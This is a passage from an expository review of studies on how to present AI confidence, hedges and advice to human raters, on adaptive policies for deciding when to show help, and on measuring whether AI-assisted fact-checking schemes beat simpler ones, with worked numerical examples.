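| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities seem to have made people more doubtful of the AI's right and wrong answers alike, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's explanations did far better, which is surprising because explanations often caused over-reliance in the fact-checking experiments. One plausible reason is that people can check an argument about a logic question using the question alone, but need outside sources to check a factual claim, such as one about algae. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, which looks like a copying error.

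The puzzle study also compares showing people the AI's confidence with having software use it. Cohen and colleagues took the answers from the group that had seen probabilities and replaced a person's answer with the AI's whenever the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They applied this rule to existing responses, so the gain may be smaller on new puzzles. Still, the result suggests that software used the probabilities better than the people who saw them.

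### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested verbal hedges on 404 crowdworkers, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

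| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The overall improvement was significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones. The group without AI had the highest accuracy, because this AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

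The researchers attached the hedges to answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about which answers to doubt. The improvement must have come from people being more careful in general. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on the others (73.6%). General caution is useful when the AI is wrong half the time, but it may do more harm than good when the AI is nearly always right.

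An exploratory breakdown by Kim and colleagues allows a rough estimate of when a hedge helps. An impersonal hedge lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI's answer was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the answer was wrong. At those rates, the hedge helps only if the answer is less than about 57% likely to be right (15.2 divided by the sum of 15.2 and 11.7). For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 70%. The AI rater was right on about 60% of DeepMind's low-confidence sentences, so showing its verdict with a first-person hedge would probably be better there than showing it without one, and leaving the verdict out would probably be better still.

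The exact wording also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% that began "I'm pretty certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be noise. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that two phrases with the same dictionary meaning will have the same effect.

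### Telling raters why an item reached them

A referral notice tells raters that the AI was unsure but doesn't give its answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested such notices with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model had deferred to humans on every photograph because its score was in a range where people tended to do better. Each person judged 80 photographs: 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's answer, and 20 with both. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on half.

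People were right 61.9% of the time with the notice alone and 58.4% with no message (p < .001). Across all conditions, showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Without a notice, the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so seeing its answer could help them less. On the ones it got wrong, they were close to guessing and easily swayed.

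If those two effects stayed the same, showing the answer would help only when the AI was at least 63% likely to be right. Before the researchers balanced the sample, the AI was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred on, so showing its answers would have done slight harm on that full set too. However, the AI had been right on nine of the ten practice images, which may have made participants trust it too much.

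Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took. They also doubt that the results will hold for other datasets or for experts. Each participant saw the notice on only half the photographs, which made those photographs stand out. But raters may soon ignore the notice if they receive only low-confidence items, because every item will have it.

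A notice can also change which mistakes people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions about written cases with or without AI predictions. Withholding the predictions most likely to mislead them undid part of the harm from inaccurate AI. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negatives, answering no when the right answer was yes. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. This is a reason for a fact-checking scheme to count wrongly passed and wrongly rejected sentences separately when testing a notice.

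Notices cause another problem if the scheme also includes a random audit. Suppose 1,400 low-confidence sentences carry a notice and 100 audit sentences don't. Raters will soon work out that the AI was confident about the unmarked ones, and may check them less carefully, which defeats the purpose of the audit. It is safer to tell raters in the instructions that the batch mixes doubtful sentences with random ones, and to leave individual sentences unmarked.

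### Marking the doubtful part

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested marks showing a model's uncertainty on a task where people could see the answer for themselves. 120 people corrected the boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Developers use data of this kind to train self-driving cars. A model can be certain that something is a cyclist and still put the edge of the box in the wrong place. For half the participants, the borders of the boxes were colored on a scale from blue to red according to how unsure the model was about their position.

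The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. The model's boxes averaged 86.9%. People raised this to 88.3% without the colors and 89.0% with them, so the colors increased people's improvement on the model's boxes by about half. Time per image fell from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds with the colors.

Both gains are somewhat fragile. The gain in speed was significant in a one-tailed test (p = .045) but not in a two-tailed model that allowed for differences between participants (p = .086). The gain in quality was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the model's boxes (p = .136), though it was still significant on the harder images (p = .040). The clearest evidence is that the colors shifted people's edits toward the boxes the model was unsure about. People edited these boxes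 more often than the ones the model was sure about when they saw the colors, but less often when they didn't.

Marking uncertainty on text has worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

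The displays did change how people worked. With shaded words, people agreed with the AI more often (73.0% compared with 67.4%), even though the shading was meant to signal doubt. People who saw scores for each step did fewer web searches and opened the AI's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores. They may have treated the detailed diagram of the AI's uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

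The displays also differed in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the level of detail may not fully explain the results. The researchers asked the model how uncertain it was about whole answers and steps, but scored each word by the probability with which the model had generated it. That probability measures how predictable the word is, and it can be low because a synonym would fit as well, even when the model is confident about the fact. In the algae sentence, the shading might fall on "fertilizers" because "nutrients" would also have fitted. A score for each claim, based on agreement between repeated runs, would be closer to what a fact-checker needs, but these experiments did not test one.

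### Showing more confidence than the AI has

Showing the AI's confidence accurately may not lead to the best decisions if people give the AI too little weight. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people use AI advice. They then worked out how to alter the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. In tests with hundreds of people on four tasks that used images, text and tables, making the AI look more confident than it was increased both the accuracy of those answers and people's confidence in them.

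An invented example shows how this can work. A rater thinks the algae sentence is 35% likely to be accurate, and a calibrated AI puts the probability at 80%. If the two have independent evidence and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the right way to combine them is to multiply their odds:

(0.35/0.65) × (0.80/0.20) ≈ 2.15

This gives a probability of about 68%, so the rater should mark the sentence accurate. But suppose the rater instead takes a weighted average of the two numbers, with a weight of 70% on their own. The result is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.485, so they mark the sentence inaccurate. If the screen shows 95% instead of 80%, the average rises to 0.53 and they mark it accurate, as they should.

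The obvious objection is that the designer is using a false number to influence what the rater believes. A rater who trusts the number can't judge when to overrule the AI, and one who notices that "95%" is right only 80% of the time will probably stop trusting the display. The adjustment also has to suit the rater, because inflated confidence would lead someone who already gives the AI too much weight to rely on it even more. If the developer uses human verdicts to check the AI, inflated confidence also makes those verdicts less independent.

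A designer who knows that raters underweight the AI can also get much of the same benefit honestly, by collecting their estimates without showing them the AI's and then combining the two in software with the proper weights. In the example, the rater would report 35%, the AI's 80% would stay hidden, and the system would arrive at 68%. The rater would have to give an estimate rather than just a yes-or-no verdict, and the rater's estimates would need calibrating too. For a rating scheme, that extra work seems better than deceiving the raters.

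### Choosing a display

When a confidence threshold determines which items raters fact-check, the sensible default is not to show them the AI's confidence. The threshold has already used most of the information in the score, and raters' time is better spent on quotations and sources.

A percentage or frequency suits people who review a wide range of items, can check them independently, and can decide how long to spend on each. Practice with feedback would help them learn what the numbers mean. A label is better when the score is too coarse to justify a percentage, as with agreement among 33 runs. None of these experiments tested a bare label, although the one-line statements of confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' study come close.

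Hedges suit products that would show people the AI's answer anyway, such as a search assistant, and the designer should test the exact wording on users. Marks work best on things a rater can inspect directly, like the edge of a box. On text, marks need to be based on a score that reflects doubt about the claim, not the wording. A referral notice suits a mixed queue where doubtful items need extra care and the AI's answer would bias the rater, as long as the items without a notice aren't there to audit the AI.

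## Adapting help to the rater and the item

Most of the schemes described so far give all raters the same help on a given item. But a quotation that saves one rater from a mistake may only slow another down, and someone who needs help with chemistry may know more about football than the AI does. An adaptive policy is a program that decides, for each rater and item, whether to show help and sometimes which kind. It learns from records of how people did with and without help.

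### One decision, step by step

Suppose a rater has marked the algae sentence inaccurate, while the AI rater rates it accurate with a confidence of 0.61. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only help available is the AI's verdict. The figures about the rater are invented.

1. The policy predicts how well the rater does without help. On similar sentences in the past, this rater was right 70% of the time.
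2. It combines that record with the AI's confidence. If the rater and the AI make independent mistakes and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds that the sentence is accurate are (0.61/0.39) × (0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.67, or a probability of 40%. The rater's answer is therefore 60% likely to be right.
3. It predicts what the rater would do with help. This rater switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, so the chance of a right answer with help is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.50.
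4. It subtracts one from the other. Help would lower the chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.50, so the policy withholds it.
5. It records what it did. If a trusted answer later becomes available, the result improves the next prediction.

Now suppose a different rater, who is right on only 55% of similar sentences, gives the same answer. The AI's verdict is then 56% likely to be right, and showing it raises the rater's chance of being right from 44% to 50%. The policy shows the verdict if that six-point gain is worth the time the rater spends reading it.

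Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, weight each mistake in the AI's advice by the probability that the person will accept that advice. They also add a penalty when the advice contradicts the person, because experts spend time and effort reconciling the two. Their program gives no advice if the person is less than 50% likely to accept it. The method draws on earlier findings that people who are sure of their own answer are less likely to change it.

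That cut-off saves time, but it leaves raters who are confidently wrong without help. The program outperformed other rule-based methods on five datasets, even with imperfect estimates of who would accept advice. However, the tests used simulated people, so they don't establish that real experts would respond the same way.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a similar idea on people. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended answer, so each person either complies or ignores it. A recommendation then changes a decision only if the person complies and would otherwise have decided differently. Learning when to give one requires data on where people go wrong, as well as on the right answers.

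Participants in an online experiment each made 25 hiring decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its recommendations only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than both people without help and any of the algorithms alone.

### Advice on about a third of the cases

Noti and Chen (2022) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In it, 1,096 crowdworkers each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm trained on 47,141 past cases made its own estimates. Participants always answered first, and those who then saw the algorithm's estimate could revise their answer.

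To decide when to show that estimate, the researchers trained a second model on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment. The model used the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first answer to predict whether the estimate would be closer than the answer to what actually happened. The estimate had been closer for 33% of those 6,250 predictions.

The experiment compared this learned policy with four others. A "perfect" policy used the actual outcomes to show advice exactly when the algorithm's prediction was closer to them, which no real system could do. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared gap between a prediction and the outcome, averaged over predictions. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

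| When people saw advice | Policy made the right choice | Score | Adopted the advice exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Learned policy | 74.1% | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Perfect policy | 100% | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The learned policy showed advice on 37% of predictions and still led to significantly better answers than showing it every time. Showing advice at random did worse than always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing when to show it.

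People with the learned policy still did slightly worse than the algorithm alone on squared error. They beat it on absolute error, but that is a less fair test because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the risk is 30% gets the best expected absolute error by answering 0%.

The policy also changed which mistakes people made. Compared with constant advice, it reduced the share of defendants who kept to their terms but were wrongly classed as high-risk from 38.0% to 22.9%. But the share of violators wrongly classed as low-risk rose from 41.8% to 51.4%.

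One possible reason is that about 70% of defendants kept to their terms, so when a person and the algorithm disagree, the lower estimate is closer to the outcome about 70% of the time. A policy can choose correctly fairly often just by showing advice when it is lower than the person's answer, and that would push people's estimates down.

The same thing could happen in fact-checking. If 90% of sentences are true, a policy trained on overall accuracy may learn to help raters who are about to reject a true sentence and neglect those who are about to pass a false one. The designer can reduce this risk by giving wrongly passed sentences more weight in training.

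### Comparing the rater's chances with the AI's

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) estimates how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on a particular case. The estimate for the AI is its calibrated confidence. The person's chance of being right is harder to estimate, because few people have already judged enough similar cases.

They address this by building a rough model of how the person decides. They used the same income-prediction task as Zhang and colleagues. The person first judges a few cases, and a program fits a decision tree to the answers and turns it into rules. The person then corrects any rules that don't match their thinking. For a new case, the program finds similar past cases with known answers, applies the rules to them, and calculates how often the person would have been right, giving more similar cases more weight.

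Suppose the AI is 65% likely to be right on one case and the person 55%, while on another the AI is 80% likely to be right and the person 90%. A rule that trusts the AI when its confidence is above 70%, and the person otherwise, picks the one less likely to be right in both cases. In a small study with 30 people, the method of Ma and colleagues was better than AI confidence alone at finding cases where only the AI or only the person would be right.

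They then tested three ways of using the estimates on 293 people. Direct Display shows people both estimates. Adaptive Workflow and Adaptive Recommendation use them implicitly, by changing how the person works or what the AI recommends. If the AI is more likely to be right, these two designs make use of people's tendency to stick close to the first answer they see. Otherwise, they encourage independent thinking.

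All three led to more appropriate trust than designs that used only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong, and they improved people's decisions. Most measures of how people felt about the process did not differ significantly.

The rule-editing step would be hard to copy in fact-checking, because a few rules can't describe how someone judges sentences on every subject. A simpler version could use the rater's record on sentences of the same subject and type. But knowing who is more likely to be right isn't enough to tell whether help is worthwhile, since the rater may ignore it or may already agree with the AI.

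### Learning which kind of help to give

A policy that chooses among several kinds of help has to predict the result of each one. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) also wanted the policy to account for later effects, such as what the person learns. Reinforcement learning suits this because it is designed to maximize total reward over a series of decisions.

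Their method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from giving help a in situation s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each recorded decision, the estimate changes as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the weight on the future and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the current estimate for showing an explanation is 0.60, the person then gets the answer right, for a reward of 1, and the best option in the next situation has an estimate of 0.50. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 − 0.60) = 0.685.

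The researchers first had 142 people make decisions about exercise prescriptions with randomly chosen kinds of help. The four kinds included an explanation without a recommendation and advice that people could request. The program then learned its policies offline, meaning from these records rather than by experimenting on people itself. Its description of each situation included the AI's uncertainty and the person's "need for cognition", a personality trait defined as the willingness to do demanding thinking that isn't required.

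One policy aimed for right answers, another aimed for learning, measured by test questions afterwards, and a third combined the two aims. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the policies that aimed for right answers led to significantly higher accuracy than any other kind of support. People using them also did better than people or the AI alone. The learning policy taught people more than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in need for cognition. The researchers suspect that learning gave too weak a signal and that none of their kinds of help reliably improved it.

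An offline policy has only the information about a new person that the program can measure at the start. Modiste, the tool presented in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), instead starts with no information about the person and learns from their answers as they work. It initially assumes a 50% error rate for every kind of support. It picks one, checks whether the person's answer is right, and updates its estimate of the error rate with that support on similar items. In its simplest version, it averages the person's errors on the most similar past items. If the person got one of five wrong with a model's answer and two of five wrong alone, the estimates are 0.20 and 0.40. Modiste also gives some preference to kinds of support it has rarely tried, so that a few unlucky results don't rule them out.

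In simulations, Modiste's personalization helped when people differed in what they were good at, and otherwise it did as well as the best single kind of support. Bhatt and colleagues also tested it on 80 people and report that personalized policies were useful when people stood to benefit from support. In one task, people answered questions on four school and university subjects, with or without a language model's answers. In the other, they identified animals in images with help from a model, a summary of experts' labels, or nothing. The researchers had corrupted some of the images to make the model and the experts reliable on different animals, so real differences between kinds of help may be less clear-cut.

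Modiste needs the right answer after every item, but a rating scheme usually exists because nobody knows the right answers. The designer would have to mix in items with trusted answers and have Modiste learn from those.

The other problem is the number of ratings needed. If a person's error rate is around 30%, ten ratings with help and ten without give a difference in error rates with a 95% margin of error of about 40 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 160 ratings of each kind. In the third wave of DeepMind's experiments, raters judged an average of 28 sentences in each condition. For raters who do so few ratings, it makes more sense to start with a policy for the average rater and adjust it slowly, or to sort people into a few broad groups.

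### Who should decide when help appears

An alternative to this modeling is to let raters ask for help when they want it. Giacchetta and colleagues compared the two approaches in user studies with 545 people, who each classified 20 items. The items were the noisy images or the emails from the researchers' earlier tests, and the help was a shortlist of categories or a model's answer. One group chose when to request help, while for the other, help was assigned by a policy based on the value of information. Some people could get help on at most six items and others on at most 14, and the researchers told those who could request it that they didn't have to use it all.

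| | Images | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people chose | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy when the policy chose | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Followed help they had requested | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Followed help the policy gave them | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The policy did significantly better on images (p = .025), while the two approaches were about equal on emails (p = .762). People followed unrequested help less often on emails (p < .001), but the difference on images was not significant (p = .084). The researchers suggest that people may value help more when they have chosen it.

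At least part of that gap has a simpler explanation. People probably ask for help when they are unsure, and an unsure person is more likely to accept an answer. The policy also gives help to people who have already made up their minds. Both groups' figures cover only items where the policy would have given help, but this doesn't remove the difference between people who asked and people who didn't.

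In an exploratory analysis, the researchers calculated what accuracy would have been if the model's prediction had replaced the person's answer wherever the policy gave help. It would have been 0.82 on images and 0.85 on emails. The gain over people's actual answers under the policy was significant only on emails (p = .004), and even there accuracy was not significantly better than when people were allowed to choose (p = .196). Replacing answers also means routing those items to the AI, so this analysis is little evidence of how to help a person who still makes the decision.

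Scarcity might make people take help more seriously, but the evidence is mixed, so a designer shouldn't count on it. In the random-advice group in Noti and Chen's experiment, people who happened to get advice less often were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). But Giacchetta and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people followed help between those who could get it on six items and those who could get it on 14.

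A more basic weakness of leaving the choice to raters is that people who are confidently wrong have no reason to ask for help. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people low in need for cognition rarely request help when it is available on demand. But raters have information the policy lacks, such as whether they grew up beside the lake in question.

A reasonable default for a rating scheme is to let the policy decide whether to offer help after the rater's first answer, and to add a button for requesting more. The policy can then offer help on confident mistakes, and raters can still get help that it failed to offer. The designer should record requested help separately so it doesn't bias the estimates. None of these studies tested this combination.

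### When raters outgrow the help

A policy that is right when the designer trains it can be wrong a few months later. The clearest example is the third wave of Jain and colleagues' experiments, by which time unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they had improved from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%.

The quotations and search results that had added six points in the second wave no longer made a significant difference. Also showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). When raters saw the reasoning and verdicts without the confidence score, the effect was not significant.

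Showing raters everything also lowered the hybrid's accuracy across all the sentences, from 90.3% with unaided raters to 88.9%. In the batch of 10,000 sentences, that would mean about 140 more mistakes, and the full display takes longer to read.

This is probably because practiced raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so quotations gave them little new information, while the AI's verdict could still lead them to abandon a right answer. By then, unaided raters were almost 14 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences.

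The experiment doesn't prove that practice caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who got more of it. Weaker raters may have dropped out between waves. Raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks and could take part in several conditions, so some "unaided" raters had probably seen the AI's help before.

Raters also slowed down, from an average of 25 ratings an hour in the first wave to 13 across the four conditions of the third. Three of those conditions included material to read, which accounts for some of the slowdown, but raters may also have become more accurate by taking more time.

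Whatever the cause, a policy trained on the second wave would have kept showing quotations beside every low-confidence sentence. It would have predicted a gain of six points, but the actual gain would have been roughly zero, and raters would still have spent time reading the quotations.

### Help today and skill tomorrow

These raters improved even though many probably had AI help, so help doesn't always prevent learning. It can still slow learning, because the help that gives the best answer today may not teach the most.

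*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who relies on an algorithm to choose medical tests. The three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting a disease. The doctor thinks they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, which badly overrates the first and most informative test.

In the model, leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the doctor's expected error. Using a test adds the square of the gap between the doctor's weight and the true one. For the first test, leaving it out adds 0.3² = 0.09 and using it adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. An algorithm that minimizes error only for the current patient therefore recommends the other two tests, for a total error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for all three.

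Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. With only two, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns to read the best test. If all patients count equally, using all three tests gives a lower total error from the third patient onwards (0.2525 compared with 0.2725 after three patients). If each patient counts a fixed fraction as much as the one before, using all three is better when that fraction is more than 64%.

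Noti and colleagues prove that the best choice of tests becomes more informative as the algorithm gives more weight to the future or as the person learns faster. They also prove that at least one optimal plan uses the same set of tests every time, so the algorithm doesn't need to begin with easy tests and introduce harder ones later.

A fact-checker might read news articles well but misread statistical tables. A policy designed for the best verdict today will keep showing articles, and the rater will never get better at tables. Showing tables could teach the rater, but the model assumes that people learn the truth about whatever they use. A rater who never finds out which verdicts were right may keep misreading tables no matter how many they see. Showing raters harder evidence to teach them therefore makes sense only if they also get feedback.

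Help can also erode raters' skill by replacing practice. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a policy's result as what people would achieve by their own decisions, plus the gain where they comply with a recommendation. Lost skill therefore lowers the result wherever people decide for themselves. Suppose a policy gives help on 30% of items and raises accuracy there by 10 points, a gain of 3 points overall. If raters come to depend on the help and do 5 points worse on the other 70%, they lose 3.5 points overall, for a net loss of 0.5 points.

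Noti and Chen's experiment offers some evidence on how selective help affects learning. People's first answers were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 52.5% of the time without advice, 58.0% when they always got advice, and 62.5% with the learned policy. This share rose significantly during the experiment only with the learned and perfect policies, which gave people less advice as they improved. But people improved mostly relative to the algorithm, and their first answers improved only weakly when measured against what defendants actually did.

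People learned partly by imitating the algorithm. It never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped predicting zero themselves. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. With the learned policy, people kept this strength and predicted zero 11.0% of the time. In a rating scheme, such imitation would make human raters less useful, because they help most when they don't share the AI's mistakes.

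### Keeping the policy up to date

Changes to the policy, like changes in raters' skill, are a reason to re-estimate it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people's response to a recommendation can depend on how the system gives recommendations in general. A rater who sees counter-evidence beside random sentences will judge it on its merits, but one who sees it only when the policy predicts a mistake may soon take it to mean "change your answer". The policy then has an effect that no one could have predicted from the original data.

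The designer has to keep withholding help from some randomly chosen ratings to notice such changes. If help raises accuracy by six points, withholding it on a tenth of ratings lowers average accuracy by only 0.6 points. But with accuracy near 75% and a tenth of ratings unaided, it takes about 9,000 ratings to estimate the effect of help to within three points, or six batches of 1,500 in the running example. If the designer instead splits the ratings evenly between aided and unaided for a short period, about 3,200 are enough, or roughly two batches.

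Short experiments of this kind are therefore better for a small scheme, and the designer should repeat them when the AI, the raters or the policy changes. New raters may still need help that experienced raters no longer do, so the effect is worth estimating separately for each group. If an experiment finds no clear gain for experienced raters, the designer should stop showing them help, since reading it takes time they could spend on other sentences.

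## Measuring whether the allocation works

Withholding help from some ratings measures only the effect of that help. The designer also has to find out whether the whole scheme produces better verdicts than a simpler one would with the same rater hours.

### What the scheme has to beat

| Alternative | What it means if the scheme does no better |
|---|---|
| The AI judges every item | The rater hours add nothing |
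| Raters judge every item | The AI saves time at best |
| Raters judge a random draw of the same size | The confidence score doesn't find mistakes that raters can correct |
| Raters see evidence on every item they judge | Choosing where to show evidence isn't worth the trouble |
| Raters see evidence on none | The evidence wastes time or misleads |

A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Jain and colleagues' third wave of experiments, for example, routing clearly beat the AI alone, but evidence added almost nothing.

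Each alternative in a comparison should get the same number of rater hours, not the same number of items. If showing raters evidence doubles the time per rating, the group without evidence should get twice as many sentences, or two votes on each.

The random draw also reveals mistakes that the AI does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance cases. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, compared with 27 when unflagged cases also received ordinary review.

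### Measures that can disagree

Raters' gain over the AI, in correct verdicts per hour, is a better measure than their total correct verdicts per hour, which can favor the wrong raters. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of low-confidence sentences. A fast rater judges 25 an hour and gets 67% right, while a careful one judges 13 an hour and gets 75% right. The fast rater produces 16.75 correct verdicts an hour and the careful one 9.75. But the AI alone would have got 15 of the fast rater's sentences right and 7.8 of the careful rater's, so the fast rater adds 1.75 correct verdicts an hour and the careful one adds 1.95.

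Sometimes AI assistance improves both accuracy and speed, so there is no trade-off between them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases about unpaid debts against a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they made 62% fewer errors on one requirement and about half as many on two others. Review time fell by 24% to 34%, although the reduction wasn't significant for two of the requirements.

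The designer should report accuracy separately for items the AI got wrong and items it got right. An overall average can hide a rater who approves everything. If 5% of items contain a mistake, that rater is right 95% of the time but catches no mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Accuracy where the AI is right is also needed because a rater who overturns everything would look perfect on the AI's mistakes.

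Weighting mistakes by their stakes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one scheme leaves 900 mistakes, ten of which are twenty times as harmful as the rest, for a weighted loss of 890 + 200 = 1,090. Another leaves 950 mistakes, but only two of the more harmful kind, for a loss of 948 + 40 = 988. The second scheme looks better, but only because it leaves eight fewer of the more harmful mistakes, which could easily be luck. The designer should also fix the weights before seeing the results, because it is easy to find weights afterwards that favor a preferred scheme.

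### How many ratings a test needs

It is most efficient to run both schemes on the same sentences. Only the sentences where one scheme is right and the other wrong then affect the comparison. If D is the share of such sentences and d is the true gain in accuracy, the number of sentences needed is about

n = 7.85 × D / d²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. If people judge 15% of sentences and disagree with the AI on 40% of those, roughly as in DeepMind's low-confidence slice, then D is 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06.

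| Comparison with the AI alone | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Different sentences for each scheme | 3,800 per scheme | 102,000 per scheme |
| The same sentences for both | 1,200 | 29,000 |
| Of these, sentences that people must rate | 180 | 4,400 |

The first row assumes that the AI alone is right on 88% of sentences. The figures in the last row are much smaller because the two schemes give identical verdicts on every sentence above the threshold. At 13 to 25 ratings an hour, a test for a two-point gain takes 7 to 14 rater hours, and one for a 0.4-point gain takes 180 to 340. Detecting a gain one-fifth as large takes 25 times the data, which is why Xu and colleagues' 952 test items were too few to show whether their gain was real.

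These are minimum figures. Collecting five votes per sentence takes five times as many ratings. Sentences from the same chatbot answer also tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than sentences from different answers. If each answer supplies four sentences and the correlation between them is 0.2, the test needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many sentences.

Testing whether evidence improves raters' accuracy takes more ratings, because the same person can't judge a sentence afresh both with and without the evidence. Detecting a rise in individual accuracy from 67% to 73% takes about 900 ratings with evidence and 900 without. Detecting a rise to 70%, which is closer to what DeepMind's repeat experiment found, takes about 3,800 of each.

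### The bias from checking doubtful items

Once the scheme is running, its records are misleading about the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI rater has judged 10,000 items. Human raters review all 1,000 low-confidence items and find 300 AI errors. They also review a random 5% of the 9,000 high-confidence items, or 450, and find 9 errors.

The raters have found 309 errors in 1,450 reviews, an error rate of 21.3%. But that is the error rate in the review queue, which contains every doubtful item and few of the others. To estimate the rate for the whole batch, the designer weights each reviewed item by one over its chance of review. A low-confidence item was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. A high-confidence item had a chance of 0.05, so it counts 20 times:

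(300 × 1 + 9 × 20) / 10,000 = 480 / 10,000 = 4.8%

Nine errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the number of errors among the high-confidence items is about 80 to 340, which puts the overall error rate between 3.8% and 6.4%. All of this uncertainty comes from the audit, so more votes on the low-confidence items would not reduce it.

The 4.8% is the error rate of the AI's verdicts before raters replace any of them. If raters replace the verdicts on the 1,000 low-confidence items and get 80% right, 200 mistakes remain among those items. Adding the estimated 180 mistakes above the threshold gives a final error rate of about 3.8%.

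The weighting works only if every item has some chance of review and the designer knows that chance. If nobody reviews high-confidence items, weighting can't account for their errors. Raters in DeepMind's experiments could also skip sentences, and if they skipped the hardest ones, the real chance of review for those was below 5%. Calibration and AUROC need the same weights because the review queue distorts them too.

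### Choosing labels to estimate a number

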